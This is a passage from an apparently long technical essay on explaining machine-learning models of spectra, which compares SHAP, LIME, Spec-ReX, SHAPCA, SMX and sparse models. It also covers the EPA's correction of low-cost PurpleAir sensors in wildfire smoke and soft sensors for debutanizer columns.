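In the three-band example, C has the highest SHAP value only because A and B split the credit for their peak. If the analyst treats A and B as one band, the peak gets 0.5 and C gets 0.3, which reverses the ranking without any change to the model or the spectrum. A broad peak that covers forty wavenumbers can rank below a narrow one for the same reason.

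Collinearity can also produce contributions with opposite signs. Suppose the signals at two neighbouring wavenumbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal. The models *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 3*x*₁ − *x*₂ then give identical predictions for every real spectrum. If a sample has both signals 0.1 above average, the SHAP values are 0.1 and 0.1 for the first model but 0.3 and −0.1 for the second. Each set of values describes its model correctly, but a chemist might look for a chemical explanation of the negative value when none exists.

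The two models differ only on spectra where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are unequal, which no sample produces. SHAP and LIME create such spectra whenever they replace the value at one wavenumber but not its neighbours. The altered spectrum has a notch or spike one point wide on a peak that spans many points. A network isn't trained on spectra like this, so its output for them may be a poor guide to how it handles spectra from real tissue.

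In *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME* (2024), Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues found these problems in a network that identified eight edible oils from their Raman spectra. For one sesame oil spectrum, the network's output for sesame was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.106. The nine most important wavenumbers accounted for only 34% or 43% of the difference, depending on how the software approximated SHAP. On the peak near 1660 cm⁻¹, which comes from carbon–carbon double bonds, 1661 had the second-highest SHAP value, while its neighbours 1658 and 1664 had the two most negative.

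### Explaining whole zones of a spectrum

Contreras and colleagues divided the spectrum into zones, with borders at the valleys between peaks. They replaced a whole zone at a time, preferably with the same zone from another measured spectrum, and calculated SHAP or LIME values per zone. The top nine zones accounted for 89% of the sesame prediction. This share is high partly because there were only 22 zones, compared with 584 wavenumbers. The clearer benefit is that each peak gets a single value with a single sign. LIME values for zones still varied somewhat between runs, and they advise against using LIME on Raman spectra.

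Blake and colleagues also alter whole segments, but their method, Spec-ReX, assigns credit differently. It calculates a segment's responsibility for a classification as

*r* = 1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other segments that have to stay alongside it so that the classification holds, but fails once the segment itself is masked. A segment that is enough on its own has a responsibility of 1. If the model needs all four segments of a spectrum, each has a responsibility of 1/4. The software then splits the responsible segments into smaller ones and repeats the calculation. In the three-band example, if the model reports disease above 0.6, it needs C and either A or B. All three bands then have a responsibility of 1/2, so A and B don't lose credit for duplicating each other.

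To mask a segment, Spec-ReX joins its two ends with a smooth quadratic curve and adds a little noise, which looks more like a real spectrum than a flat line does. Blake and colleagues tested how much this choice of mask matters on simulated spectra. They mixed the spectra of four or five biochemicals and added one to three artificial peaks to mark each class, so they knew which regions a correct explanation should highlight. A small CNN classified the spectra with 99.9% accuracy.

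| Method | Share of importance located at the added peaks |
|---|---|
| Spec-ReX, quadratic masking | 56% |
| Spec-ReX, straight-line masking | 44% |
| SHAP, best of three versions | 26% |
| Spec-ReX, masking with the mean | 22% |
| Spec-ReX, masking with the minimum | 9% |
| Grad-CAM | 1% |

With the best masking, Spec-ReX was much more precise than SHAP, although 44% of its importance still fell outside the peaks. With the worst masking, it did worse than SHAP on the same network. The choice of substitute values for masking therefore affected the result as much as the choice of method did. The team that developed Spec-ReX also designed the test, which suits a method that highlights few regions.

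### What the explanations highlighted in tissue

On the oesophageal spectra, the small CNN and the ResNet relied on different regions, even though they were trained on the same data for the same task. Each explanation may accurately describe its own network, but a doctor who treated the highlighted regions as signs of cancer would get a different list from each.

For the oral model, Blake and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with VIP, a standard importance score for PLS. VIP, SHAP and Spec-ReX agreed most closely at 1054 to 1062 cm⁻¹, where carbohydrate and phosphate vibrations overlap. Earlier work had linked this region to oral cancer. The SHAP values for benign tissue were equal in size and opposite in sign to those for malignant tissue, as they should be in a linear model with two classes, because raising the score for one class lowers the score for the other by the same amount.

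### Explanations built on components

Zones can only group neighbours, but a molecule often has several peaks far apart. Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPCA*, group wavenumbers that vary together, wherever they are:

1. Compress the spectra with sparse principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of wavenumbers that captures much of the variation between samples, and most of the weights are exactly zero.
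2. Train a classifier on the component scores, ten per spectrum in their tests.
3. Calculate a SHAP value for each component.
4. Spread each value over the wavenumbers in proportion to the size of their weights, and colour the spectrum to show where it lies above or below the average.

SHAPCA was tested on Raman spectra from the inside of the cheek. The full dataset had 484 spectra from 77 patients, but the test used only those of healthy tissue and potentially malignant lesions, with no patient in both the training and the test set. A second dataset had 5,215 reflectance spectra of bone cement and five animal tissues of the kinds surgeons encounter in bone operations. Stability was measured by training five models on different parts of the data and comparing their explanations for the same test spectra using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two explanations have the same pattern and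 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

| | Cheek, all wavenumbers | Cheek, SHAPCA | Bone surgery, all wavenumbers | Bone surgery, SHAPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random forest | 74.0% | 72.3% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy, support vector machine | 75.7% | 68.1% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Similarity of explanations, random forest | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Similarity of explanations, support vector machine | −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

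The explanations of the most accurate cheek model bore no resemblance to each other from one training run to the next. SHAPCA made them somewhat more consistent but lowered accuracy by almost eight percentage points. It also cannot explain an existing full-spectrum model, because the classifier has to learn from the components, so a hospital that adopted SHAPCA would have to replace its black box.

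The largest gain was for bone cement, where the similarity for a random forest, averaged over the whole class, rose from 0.33 to 0.97. Bone cement's spectrum is so different from living tissue's that many parts of it are each enough to identify the material, and plain SHAP highlighted different parts each time. Zhang and colleagues present the higher similarity as an improvement, and it is one for a user who wants a repeatable answer. But part of the increase comes from using only ten components, which leaves the explanation fewer ways to vary. High similarity also doesn't show that an explanation is useful, since a method that highlighted the same region for every model would score a perfect 1.

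### Turning an explanation into a threshold

*Spectral Model Explainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) describes SMX, which explains a model's behaviour over a whole dataset through rules about zones of the spectrum chosen by an expert. SMX reduces each zone to one score per sample and cuts the scores at several thresholds, which gives rules such as "the calcium score is above −0.36". For the samples that satisfy a rule, it replaces the zone with the median spectrum and measures how much the model's output changes. It repeats this on random subsets of the data and combines the results into a ranking.

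SMX can also draw each threshold as a spectrum. If *x̄* is the average spectrum in the zone, *w* the weights that produce the score and τ the threshold, then

threshold spectrum = *x̄* + τ*w*

An analyst can lay this curve over a new measurement and see which side of the boundary the sample is on. In a test on 212 Brazilian soils, a PLS model separated fertile from less fertile soil using X-ray fluorescence, in which each element emits X-rays of characteristic energies. SMX, SHAP and two other methods all ranked the calcium, manganese, silicon and iron zones highest. Calcium's high ranking makes sense because the soil scientists included calcium in their definition of fertility.

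Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets from X-ray fluorescence and gamma-ray measurements, using three kinds of model. To test whether the explanations matched the models, they erased the zones in order of importance and recorded how much the output changed. SMX did not differ detectably from the other methods in six of seven comparisons, though eight datasets are too few to detect small differences. In the seventh, SHAP did better on the neural network, the least readable of the three models (*p* = 0.009). For two of the models, SMX agreed with experts' lists of plausible zones more often than SHAP did, but SMX works within zones that experts drew. Nobody has yet shown that SMX works on Raman or infrared spectra, whose peaks overlap more.

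One network in the study correctly identified fertile soils in all its training samples but in only 44% of the test samples. Always choosing the more common class would have been right about 70% of the time. Explanations of such models mixed real signals with background noise, whichever method produced them. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend checking a model's accuracy before reading any explanation of it.

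### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that better methods cannot fully solve the problem. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. A doctor who cannot rely on the explanation then has no reason to rely on the model either, and must troubleshoot both.

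A second model can also match an opaque model's output and still explain it wrongly. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the US data she has worked with, so a second model could imitate the predictions using race, a factor the original never used. This mistake is easy to make with spectra because nearly every wavenumber has neighbours that could replace it in a model. A LIME model might reproduce a network's output from the shoulder of a peak when the network uses the centre.

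The argument is strongest against methods like LIME that build a second model. SHAP and Spec-ReX measure only how the output changes when certain parts of the spectrum are replaced in a certain way, and that measurement can be exact. For a linear model with average values as substitutes, the SHAP value of a wavenumber is its coefficient times the difference between the sample's value there and the average. It is still uncertain whether the measurement is useful, and the masking results in the table above show how much it can depend on the substitute values.

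Rudin's other complaint is harder to answer. A map of important regions shows which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. She reproduces two nearly identical maps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. Similarly, a pathologist can't tell from a highlight at 1060 cm⁻¹ whether a taller, broader or shifted peak counts as evidence of cancer. The colours in SHAPCA and the threshold spectra in SMX partly address this by showing whether the signal is high or low.

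### Using explanations to refute a model

Passos proposes a more modest use for explanation maps, which is to try to prove the model wrong. Researchers commonly call a model interpretable when its map overlaps with known absorption bands. The proposal consists of four checks for near-infrared networks, but it applies equally well to models of Raman and infrared spectra.

To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, the analyst removes or scrambles the highlighted regions and measures how much the prediction worsens. Blake and colleagues did this for the small oesophageal CNN. Deleting regions in the order given by Spec-ReX or SHAP reduced the network's confidence about equally fast, and faster than the order given by Grad-CAM. In a stricter test on the oral data, they retrained the PLS-DA model without the highlighted regions. Its accuracy did not fall measurably, nor did it when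 they removed random regions instead. The original model may well have used the band near 1060 cm⁻¹, but the diagnosis did not depend on it, because the rest of the spectrum contained enough of the same information.

The explanation should be stable, meaning that it should change little with a new random seed, a resampled training set or a slightly different signal correction. The cheek model with a similarity of −0.07 clearly fails this check.

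One sanity check is to apply the explanation method to a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps still highlight the familiar peaks, the method is reflecting the shape of the spectrum, not how the model makes its predictions. The test with shuffled glucose values described earlier checks predictions in a similar way.

Different explanation methods should point to the same spectral regions, but three methods disagreed about a network that Blake and colleagues trained to detect DNA in simulated mixtures. Spec-ReX gave most weight to regions near 1336, 1374 and 1419 cm⁻¹, SHAP to 816 and 1153 cm⁻¹, and Grad-CAM to 489, 558, 695 and 769 cm⁻¹. DNA has many peaks, so a spectroscopist could have justified much of each list.

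That last result shows why a chemically plausible highlight is weak evidence. Biological spectra have so many assigned bands that a random highlight has a good chance of landing on one. Contreras and colleagues concluded that their oil network was free of bias because its most important regions matched known peaks of oils and fats. But all eight oils have those peaks, so the match is little help in explaining how the network told them apart. The network was also often wrong, recognising only 37% of the grape seed oil spectra and half of the peanut oil spectra.

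An explanation can highlight the right peak even when something other than the target substance produces it. Blake and colleagues repeated the DNA experiment with real mixtures dried on steel, and a network classified them with 93.3% accuracy. SHAP gave the most weight to 1002 cm⁻¹ for samples with DNA and to 1001 cm⁻¹ for samples without it, which suggests that the network used a tiny shift in a peak. Every mixture also contained phenylalanine, whose strongest Raman peak is near 1003 cm⁻¹. The network may therefore have detected the added DNA's effect on the phenylalanine, an approach that would fail in tissue, where phenylalanine varies for other reasons. Testing mixtures with different amounts of phenylalanine would show whether the network relied on this effect.

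An explanation is most useful when it leads to an experiment that could prove it wrong, as this one could. The test Passos proposed for the shoulders of the water band, described earlier, is another example.

### Building a sparse model from the start

The alternative is to train a model that needs no separate explanation. *Spectra-Scope* (Johnson, Fajardo and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for this from the Toyota Research Institute. The software converts spectra into features such as the shape of the curve in each region, then fits either a random forest or a sparse linear model. The sparse method fits a regression with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero, removes the inputs with small coefficients, and repeats both steps on the rest.

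The software also offers the fused lasso, a linear model that deals with neighbouring wavelengths directly. It minimises

½‖*y* − X*b*‖² + λ Σ |*bⱼ*₊₁ − *bⱼ*|

The second term penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients, so the coefficients stay constant across whole regions and change only where this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This has much the same effect as spectral zones, except that the data determine the borders and the zones are part of the model.

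On visible and near-infrared spectra of wine grapes, the sparse models predicted sugar content better than random forests did. One kept 88 of 899 inputs, and another kept 31 of 157 features describing the spectrum's shape. The largest coefficients were near 550 nm and 970 nm, the latter in the water band. Random forests were consistently more accurate at predicting the distance between titanium atoms and their neighbours from simulated X-ray spectra. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the relationship between spectrum and target is less linear there than for the grapes, which could explain the difference. They did not test neural networks or medical data, so their results cannot show what a hospital would lose by choosing a sparse model.

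Collinearity also affects sparse models. When several neighbouring wavelengths carry the same information, the penalty may keep one and drop the others for no chemical reason, and 88 coefficients are still a lot to interpret. On the same grapes, the random forest relied most on 650 to 680 nm, close to where chlorophyll absorbs, so it may have estimated sugar partly from colour. The 811 wavelengths that the sparse model dropped are at least certain to have no effect on its output, and no map of a neural network can provide that certainty.

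Comparing an opaque model with a simple one also shows whether the opaque model has any extra accuracy worth explaining. Contreras and colleagues compared the oil network, which had 446,182 adjustable parameters, with a linear method that compresses each spectrum into 77 components and separates the oils with flat boundaries. The network scored 0.80 and the linear method 0.82 on a measure that combines missed and false identifications, where 1 is perfect.

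## Correcting low-cost air sensors in wildfire smoke

People had installed thousands of cheap air sensors that read much too high in smoke, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed a calibration model the public could use. It tested models with up to 16 fitted numbers and chose one with three, which anyone can apply with a calculator. The case also raises the question of how far a model can adjust a sensor's reading before the result is no longer a measurement.

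### How a laser estimates the weight of smoke

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Agencies report their concentration in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). The US reference method draws air through a filter for 24 hours and weighs what the filter collects. In a PurpleAir sensor, which costs $230 to $260, a fan draws air past a laser, a detector at right angles to the beam records the light the particles scatter, and software estimates their mass from that reading.

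The conversion depends on the particles' properties. Plantower, which makes the laser units, calibrated them on the air of several Chinese cities, and particles elsewhere can scatter more or less light per microgram. deSouza, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Networks of Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors*, list the main causes of error. Particles absorb water in humid air and swell, scattering more light for the same dry mass, so the sensors overestimate them. The sensors also cannot detect particles smaller than about 0.3 micrometres. They underestimate desert dust because large grains scatter little light for their weight and the weak fan draws in few of them.

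In wildfire smoke, the sensors read about twice the true value. Delp and Singer (2020), in *Wildfire Smoke Adjustment Factors for Low-Cost and Professional PM2.5 Monitors*, found that multiplying PurpleAir readings by 0.48 corrected them for the Camp Fire in Northern California. The best factor differs between fires, but they estimate that using one factor for all fires reduces the bias to at most 20 to 30%.

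### Choosing a national formula

Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, compared PurpleAir sensors with official monitors at the same sites. They used only sensors that air agencies had confirmed were in place, because private owners sometimes take a sensor indoors or enter a false location for privacy. Each PurpleAir contains two laser units, and they discarded days when the two disagreed badly. This left about 12,000 daily averages from 50 sensors in 16 states. Iowa had supplied more than half of the original data, and they cut its share to match California's.

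They then fitted models of increasing complexity, which combined the sensor's reading with relative humidity, temperature and dew point:

| Model | Fitted numbers | Error in fitting (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 2 | 2.88 |
| Reading and humidity | 3 | 2.52 |
| Reading and a nonlinear humidity term | 4 | 2.86 |
| Reading, humidity and their product | 4 | 2.48 |
| Reading, humidity, temperature and all products | 8 | 2.46 |
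| The same with dew point | 16 | 2.42 |

More terms nearly always fit the data better, so Barkjohn and colleagues ran two blocked tests, one on states and one on 12-week periods that they had kept out of training. Adding humidity to the simplest model reduced the average absolute error by 0.3 to 0.4 µg/m³. The more complex models did not reduce the bias or the root mean square error in unseen states any further, and their coefficients varied more with the choice of training data. The agency's formula is therefore

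PM2.5 = 0.524 × *PA* − 0.0862 × *RH* + 5.75

where *PA* is the average reading of the two laser units and *RH* is the relative humidity in percent, as measured inside the sensor.

The formula reduced the root mean square error of daily averages from 8 to 3 µg/m³, at an average concentration of 9 µg/m³. In states left out of training, it gave the correct category of the air quality index (AQI), the scale that US agencies use for health advice, on 91% of days. On the other days, it was off by one category.

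The coefficients make physical sense up to a point. The 0.524 is close to the factor for the Camp Fire, and the negative humidity coefficient fits the fact that particles swell in damp air. In theory, though, the swelling should accelerate as the air approaches saturation, yet a nonlinear term based on that theory hardly helped. The humidity sensor also sits in a warm housing and reads 10 to 24% too dry, so its coefficient partly corrects for the housing. As with PLS, people can follow the arithmetic more easily than they can explain each coefficient.

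### One reading through the formula

Suppose a sensor shows a daily average of 80 µg/m³ at 30% humidity. The correction multiplies the reading by 0.524, which gives 41.9, then subtracts 0.0862 × 30, or 2.6, for humidity and adds a constant 5.75. The estimate is 45.1 µg/m³, which changes the AQI category from "unhealthy" to "unhealthy for sensitive groups". At 70% humidity the estimate would be 41.6, so even a large change in humidity affects the estimate much less than multiplying the reading by 0.524 does.

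The formula's weak points are also easy to find. It gives 5.75 µg/m³ for a reading of zero in completely dry air. Barkjohn and colleagues suggest assuming 50% humidity if the humidity sensor fails. If the true humidity is 20% or 80%, the resulting error is 30 × 0.0862, or about 2.6 µg/m³.

### Extending the formula to extreme smoke

The 2021 data included few smoky days. Only 3.8% of the reference values were above 20 µg/m³, while some communities near fires have had more than 800 µg/m³ for hours. In *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* (2022), Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues tested the formula on hourly data from 27 sensors, 15 of them at smoke-affected sites. They looked for the simplest model whose average bias stayed within 10% at every AQI threshold and at 500 µg/m³, the level above which California employers must make outdoor workers wear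 respirators.

The original formula met this standard up to the threshold for the worst category, "hazardous", then about 250 µg/m³. At higher concentrations it read too low, because the sensor's response is no longer linear. For readings of 611 or more, Barkjohn and colleagues therefore switched to a quadratic formula:

PM2.5 = 0.000421 × *PA*² + 0.392 × *PA* + 3.44

For a reading of 800 at 30% humidity, the linear formula gives 422 µg/m³ and the quadratic one gives 586, so only an employer using the quadratic formula would conclude that respirators are compulsory.

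Between readings of 570 and 611, the correction uses a weighted mixture of the two formulas, and the estimate rises from about 300 to 400 µg/m³. An error of one unit in the reading changes the estimate by about 2.4 units in this range, but by only 0.524 units below it. All of these estimates fall in the "hazardous" category, so the health advice stays the same.

The corrected sensors still performed worse in smoke. For hourly averages, only 5 of the 15 smoke-affected sensors met all of the EPA's performance targets, while 12 of the 13 sensors in ordinary air met or nearly met them. When official monitors read in the "hazardous" range, the corrected sensors gave a lower category 12% of the time. Some of these sensors were up to 3 kilometres from the nearest monitor, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in smoke between the two locations.

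### A proprietary model in the 2018 fires

Rudin uses the 2018 California wildfires to show the danger of secret models. According to Rudin, Google displayed air quality estimates from BreezoMeter's proprietary machine-learning model during the fires. The model rated the air as "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities" while several other models rated it dangerously bad and people reported ash on their cars. Rudin argues that the EPA's free index would have been reliable, and that the public will never learn why BreezoMeter's model was wrong.

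*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the story, but Rudin co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither account names the fire or gives the pollution levels. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (2018) confirms that BreezoMeter supplied Google's air quality results from March 2018. It also reports erratic values in the first day, with Beijing's rating changing from horrible to excellent.

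If Rudin's account is right, it is a stronger argument against secrecy than against complexity, because the EPA's linear formula would also have read too low in extreme smoke. The index from official monitors also has gaps, since the nearest monitor to a fire can be 50 to 100 miles away. Companies such as BreezoMeter estimate the air quality between monitors, and a good model could be useful there. But outsiders could compare the EPA's formula with the monitors, find where it failed and propose a replacement, whereas users of a secret model can only notice that its output looks wrong.

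Publishing a formula also lets other researchers find mistakes in how people use it. PurpleAir sensors report two versions of each reading, which are identical in clean air but differ by 50% in heavy smoke. The company had the two labels swapped until 2019. In 2022, Nilson and colleagues published a rival formula and named the wrong version as its input. Barkjohn and colleagues compared it with their own formula, and Nilson's team later issued a correction. In 2024, Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues, in *Correction*, revised their comparison and fixed a calculation error in one of their figures. The data behind the original formula are also public, in the EPA's *Dataset Development and Application of a United States wide correction for PM2.5*.

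Public formulas can still confuse people when each map uses a different one. Kowatek's *Why It's So Confusing to Determine Air Quality in Los Angeles* (2025) reports that in January 2025, a single PurpleAir sensor near Los Angeles airport had an AQI of 28 on the government's AirNow site, 20 on the Watch Duty app and 5 on PurpleAir's own map. All three values indicated healthy air, and the article attributes the differences to different calculations and processing delays. According to its current help page, Google uses the station closest to the user when it has room for only one value.

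### Carrying a correction to other sites and seasons

The EPA compared only regression formulas. In Denver, deSouza and colleagues tested the same 16 kinds of formula against five machine-learning models, including random forests and a neural network. The city had placed 24 sensors, mostly outside schools, that used the same laser unit as PurpleAir's. Five official monitoring sites supplied hourly reference values from January to September 2021.

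They built several versions of each model. One used all nine months of data, another used only the first two weeks of January, and a third used those two weeks plus two weeks in May. The table gives root mean square errors over the whole period. Uncorrected readings had an error of 6.5 µg/m³.

| Model | Built on nine months | Built on two weeks in January | Built on two weeks each in January and May |
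|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Reading and humidity | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Regression with 16 fitted numbers | 3.1 | 33.0 | 6.7 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Random forest | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Random forest with time inputs | 1.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The errors in the first column, where the forests look twice as accurate, come from the same data used to build the models. When deSouza and colleagues left out one monitoring site at a time, some complex models had lower errors on average but not at every site, and the errors of simple and complex models did not differ significantly. Five sites are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the forests.

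The worst result came from a transparent model, a regression with 16 coefficients. During the two weeks in January it was more accurate than the humidity formula, with an error of 2.8 against 3.1. But because it multiplies the reading, humidity, temperature and dew point together, its errors grew enormously in weather warmer than that in its training data. The random forest averages training values, so its predictions stayed within their range, which limited its errors. As with the kiwifruit models that had too many PLS components, the regression's errors came from flexibility and extrapolation, not opacity.

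The choice of model also affected which sensor the city would identify as the most polluted. Across all 89 calibrations in the study, an average of 4.4 different sensors ranked first in any given hour, compared with 2.4 for weekly averages. A city that wanted to know which school had the worst air would get more consistent answers from weekly data.

### When an adjusted reading stops being a measurement

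One of the forests used the time of day and the month as inputs. These don't affect the laser, but they help predict pollution because traffic and weather follow daily and seasonal patterns. In 2018, Hagler and colleagues asked when such an adjusted reading stops being a measurement.

A calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the true concentration averages 9 µg/m³ with a standard deviation of 5, as in the EPA's data, and that a poor sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 8. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error is

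estimate = *w* × reading + (1 − *w*) × 9, where *w* = 5² / (5² + 8²) = 0.28

The model's typical error is 4.2 µg/m³, about half the sensor's own. But if smoke raises the true concentration to 100 µg/m³ and the sensor correctly reads 100, the model estimates only 35. Its typical error is low because most days are ordinary, but it greatly underestimates pollution on smoky days, when people most need an accurate reading.

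An ordinary regression that predicts the monitor's value from the sensor's does some of this averaging. Barkjohn and colleagues largely avoided the averaging by fitting the sensor's reading as a function of the true concentration and then solving for the concentration. Adding temperature reduced the error only slightly in the national data, so they left it out. They know of no direct effect of temperature on how particles scatter light, and suggest that it improved corrections in some single-city studies because it tracked local patterns in the particles.

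A blank, like those described earlier for gas and glucose, would help show how much a model relies on such patterns. If a technician supplies filtered air so that the laser reads zero, the EPA's formula gives 1.4 µg/m³ at 50% humidity. A model that relied heavily on the hour and month would still report pollution typical of that time.

### Traceability and an uncertainty budget

People who rely on a measurement usually expect to know what it is based on and how far off it could be. Traceability, the documented chain of comparisons behind a measurement, shows what it is based on, provided that the error at each step is known. For a corrected PurpleAir reading, the chain leads through the formula to continuous official monitors, then to filter samples, and finally to a laboratory balance checked against standard weights.

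Barkjohn and colleagues examined part of this chain. Only about a fifth of their reference data came from filters. They found comparisons with filters for 24 of the 46 continuous monitors, and 10 of those read between 10% and 30% too high. All 10 were versions of one model, the Teledyne T640, which, like the low-cost sensors, estimates mass from scattered light. A formula fitted only to continuous monitors had a coefficient of 0.537 for the sensor's reading, compared with 0.492 for one fitted only to filters. At a sensor reading of 80 µg/m³, that difference changes the corrected value by 3.6 µg/m³.

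An uncertainty budget lists the estimated size of each source of error and combines them into a total. If the errors are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total, as with the reference errors discussed earlier. The budget below illustrates this for a reading of 80 from a sensor whose humidity unit has failed. Assuming 50% humidity gives an estimate of 43.4 µg/m³.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Standard deviation (µg/m³) |
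|---|---|---|
| Scatter between corrected sensors and monitors | 3 µg/m³ | 3.0 |
| Bias of the monitors | up to 10% either way | 2.5 |
| Unknown humidity | up to 30 points either way | 1.5 |
| Combined | | 4.2 |

The lower two sizes are limits, and dividing a limit by √3 gives the standard deviation if every value within it is equally likely. Doubling the combined standard deviation gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, here 43 ± 8 µg/m³. The range would have to be wider in heavy smoke, because the scatter of 3 µg/m³ was measured mostly in clean air. The 2022 study found an error of 31 µg/m³ at the threshold for "hazardous".

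### Good predictions and bad measurements

The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug argued in 2022 that a good prediction can be a bad measurement. Mussgnug's example was poverty, which researchers estimate from satellite images with models trained on household surveys. Developers who describe this as prediction try to reproduce the survey's result. They can then leave others to decide whether the survey measures poverty well, although users will treat the model's output as a measurement of poverty.

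A model trained to predict the readings of a T640 monitor that reads 30% too high would learn to read 30% too high as well, and its test error would still look excellent. In 2022, Barkjohn and colleagues dealt with this by excluding T640 data above 35 µg/m³, where the monitors' response may not be linear. That decision required a comparison with filters and some knowledge of how the monitor works, because prediction error alone could not have shown that the data should be excluded.

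A defender of black boxes can reply, in line with London's view of medicine, that thorough testing is enough and none of this requires a readable formula. An agency could train a network on filter samples, test it on data from other states and seasons, and publish its errors. An analyst could even fill in the humidity line of the budget by varying the network's humidity input and recording how the output changes.

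This reply seems right about traceability, which depends on the reference data and the tests, not the form of the model. It is less convincing about the stated uncertainty, which holds only for conditions like those in the tests. The January regression in Denver, for example, would have passed a test in January. The humidity term in the EPA's formula is the same at every reading below 570, whereas a network's response to humidity could change with the amount of smoke, so the analyst would have to check it at each smoke level. A network could still count as a measuring instrument if it used only the sensor's own signals and passed such tests, but a formula that drew mainly on the month would not, even if it were simple and readable.

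Even the best-documented corrections are uncertain, because the sensors detect only part of what is in the air and the conversions estimate the total from that part. When asked which of PurpleAir's conversions to trust, the air quality researcher Anthony Wexler called them "an intelligent guess, but it's a guess", in UC Davis' *Making Sense of Air Quality Sensors*.

### How agencies use corrected readings in 2025 and 2026

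US agencies use corrected sensors for different purposes from official monitors. *Air Sensor Network Analysis Tool* (2025) reports that regulatory monitoring relies on the filter method and monitors with equivalent accuracy, while low-cost sensors supplement them by showing differences between neighbourhoods. *Sensortoolkit* (2025), which presents software for evaluating sensors, lists non-regulatory and informational uses and warns that data quality varies widely. A corrected PurpleAir reading can therefore help someone decide whether to go for a run, but it does not determine whether a county meets the legal limit.

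The federal Fire and Smoke Map, which applies the EPA's correction, shows official monitors as circles and PurpleAir sensors as squares, as KQED's *Making Sense of Purple Air vs. AirNow* explains. A notice warns that the sensors do not meet the standards for regulatory monitors. Cities direct residents to the map. The City of Sacramento's *Air Quality* page, for example, recommends it for readings from the city's own pilot sensors.

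Calibration against official monitors remains a prominent approach, according to the review *Citizen Science in Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026). Some manufacturers now supply their own corrections, which can change during a study. *Evaluation of Long-Term Performance of Six PM2.5 Sensor Types* (2025) assessed one brand, Clarity, on both its raw readings and the company's 2021 wildfire correction, which Clarity had replaced by the time the evaluation was published. Comparing readings across such a change requires the raw values and a record of which correction produced each estimate.

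## Estimated measurements in chemical plants

Chemical plants often display the composition of a product before any instrument has analysed it, whereas a PurpleAir sensor shines its laser on the particles whose weight it reports. A soft sensor, a model that estimates a hard-to-measure variable from easily measured ones, calculates the composition from temperatures, pressures and flows. If Rudin is right, a simple model should lose little accuracy on structured data like these.

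### Butane at the bottom of a column

A debutanizer is a distillation column that removes butane and lighter gases from gasoline in an oil refinery. Heat at the bottom boils the liquid, and the vapour rises through trays while liquid runs down over them. Butane boils at a lower temperature than gasoline, so it collects at the top, where a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of this liquid returns to the column as reflux. The gasoline leaves at the bottom, and operators want as little butane in it as possible.

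In the refinery that supplied the best-known public dataset, the gas chromatograph that measures the butane sits on a later column some distance away, so its result arrives 30 to 75 minutes late, according to Kumar Pani (2016). The soft sensor estimates the butane immediately from seven inputs: four temperatures (one at the top, one at the sixth tray and two at the bottom), the pressure at the top, the reflux flow, and the flow of top product to the next unit. A mixture with more butane boils at a lower temperature, so a low temperature at the bottom suggests too much butane. Pressure also changes the boiling point, so the model needs pressure as well as temperature.

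If the estimate rises above its target, a controller can supply more heat at once. The delayed chromatograph results are then used to correct the soft sensor, as the textbook *Soft Sensors for Monitoring and Control of Industrial Processes* describes. But too much heat also drives heavier molecules out of the top. In *Soft sensor design for the optimisation of parallel debutaniser columns*, Küsel, Wiid and Craig (2020) describe two columns at the South African company Sasol where butane left in the motor fuel sometimes ended up in a flare. They planned a controller that would push butane out of the top until the estimated share of five-carbon molecules there reached its limit. Technicians sampled that stream only three times a week, far too rarely for control. With a less accurate estimate, the plant has to stay further from the limit and burns more butane.

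### Tests on the public data

Fortuna and Graziani used neural networks for this task in *Soft Sensors for Product Quality Monitoring in Debutanizer Distillation Columns* (2005). Fortuna and colleagues later published 2,394 records from a debutanizer. Kumar Pani built models on half of the records and tested them on the other half. The table also includes results that Kumar Pani quotes from Ge and Song. The error values for those results are approximate because they come from a chart. Butane values are on a normalised scale, not in percent.

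| Model | Root mean square error | Correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple linear regression | 0.999 | 0.40 |
| Principal component regression | 0.151 | 0.15 |
| PLS (Ge and Song) | 0.165 | 0.40 |
| Least-squares support vector machine (Ge and Song) | 0.142 | 0.91 |
| Neural network, best of three | 0.076 | 0.86 |

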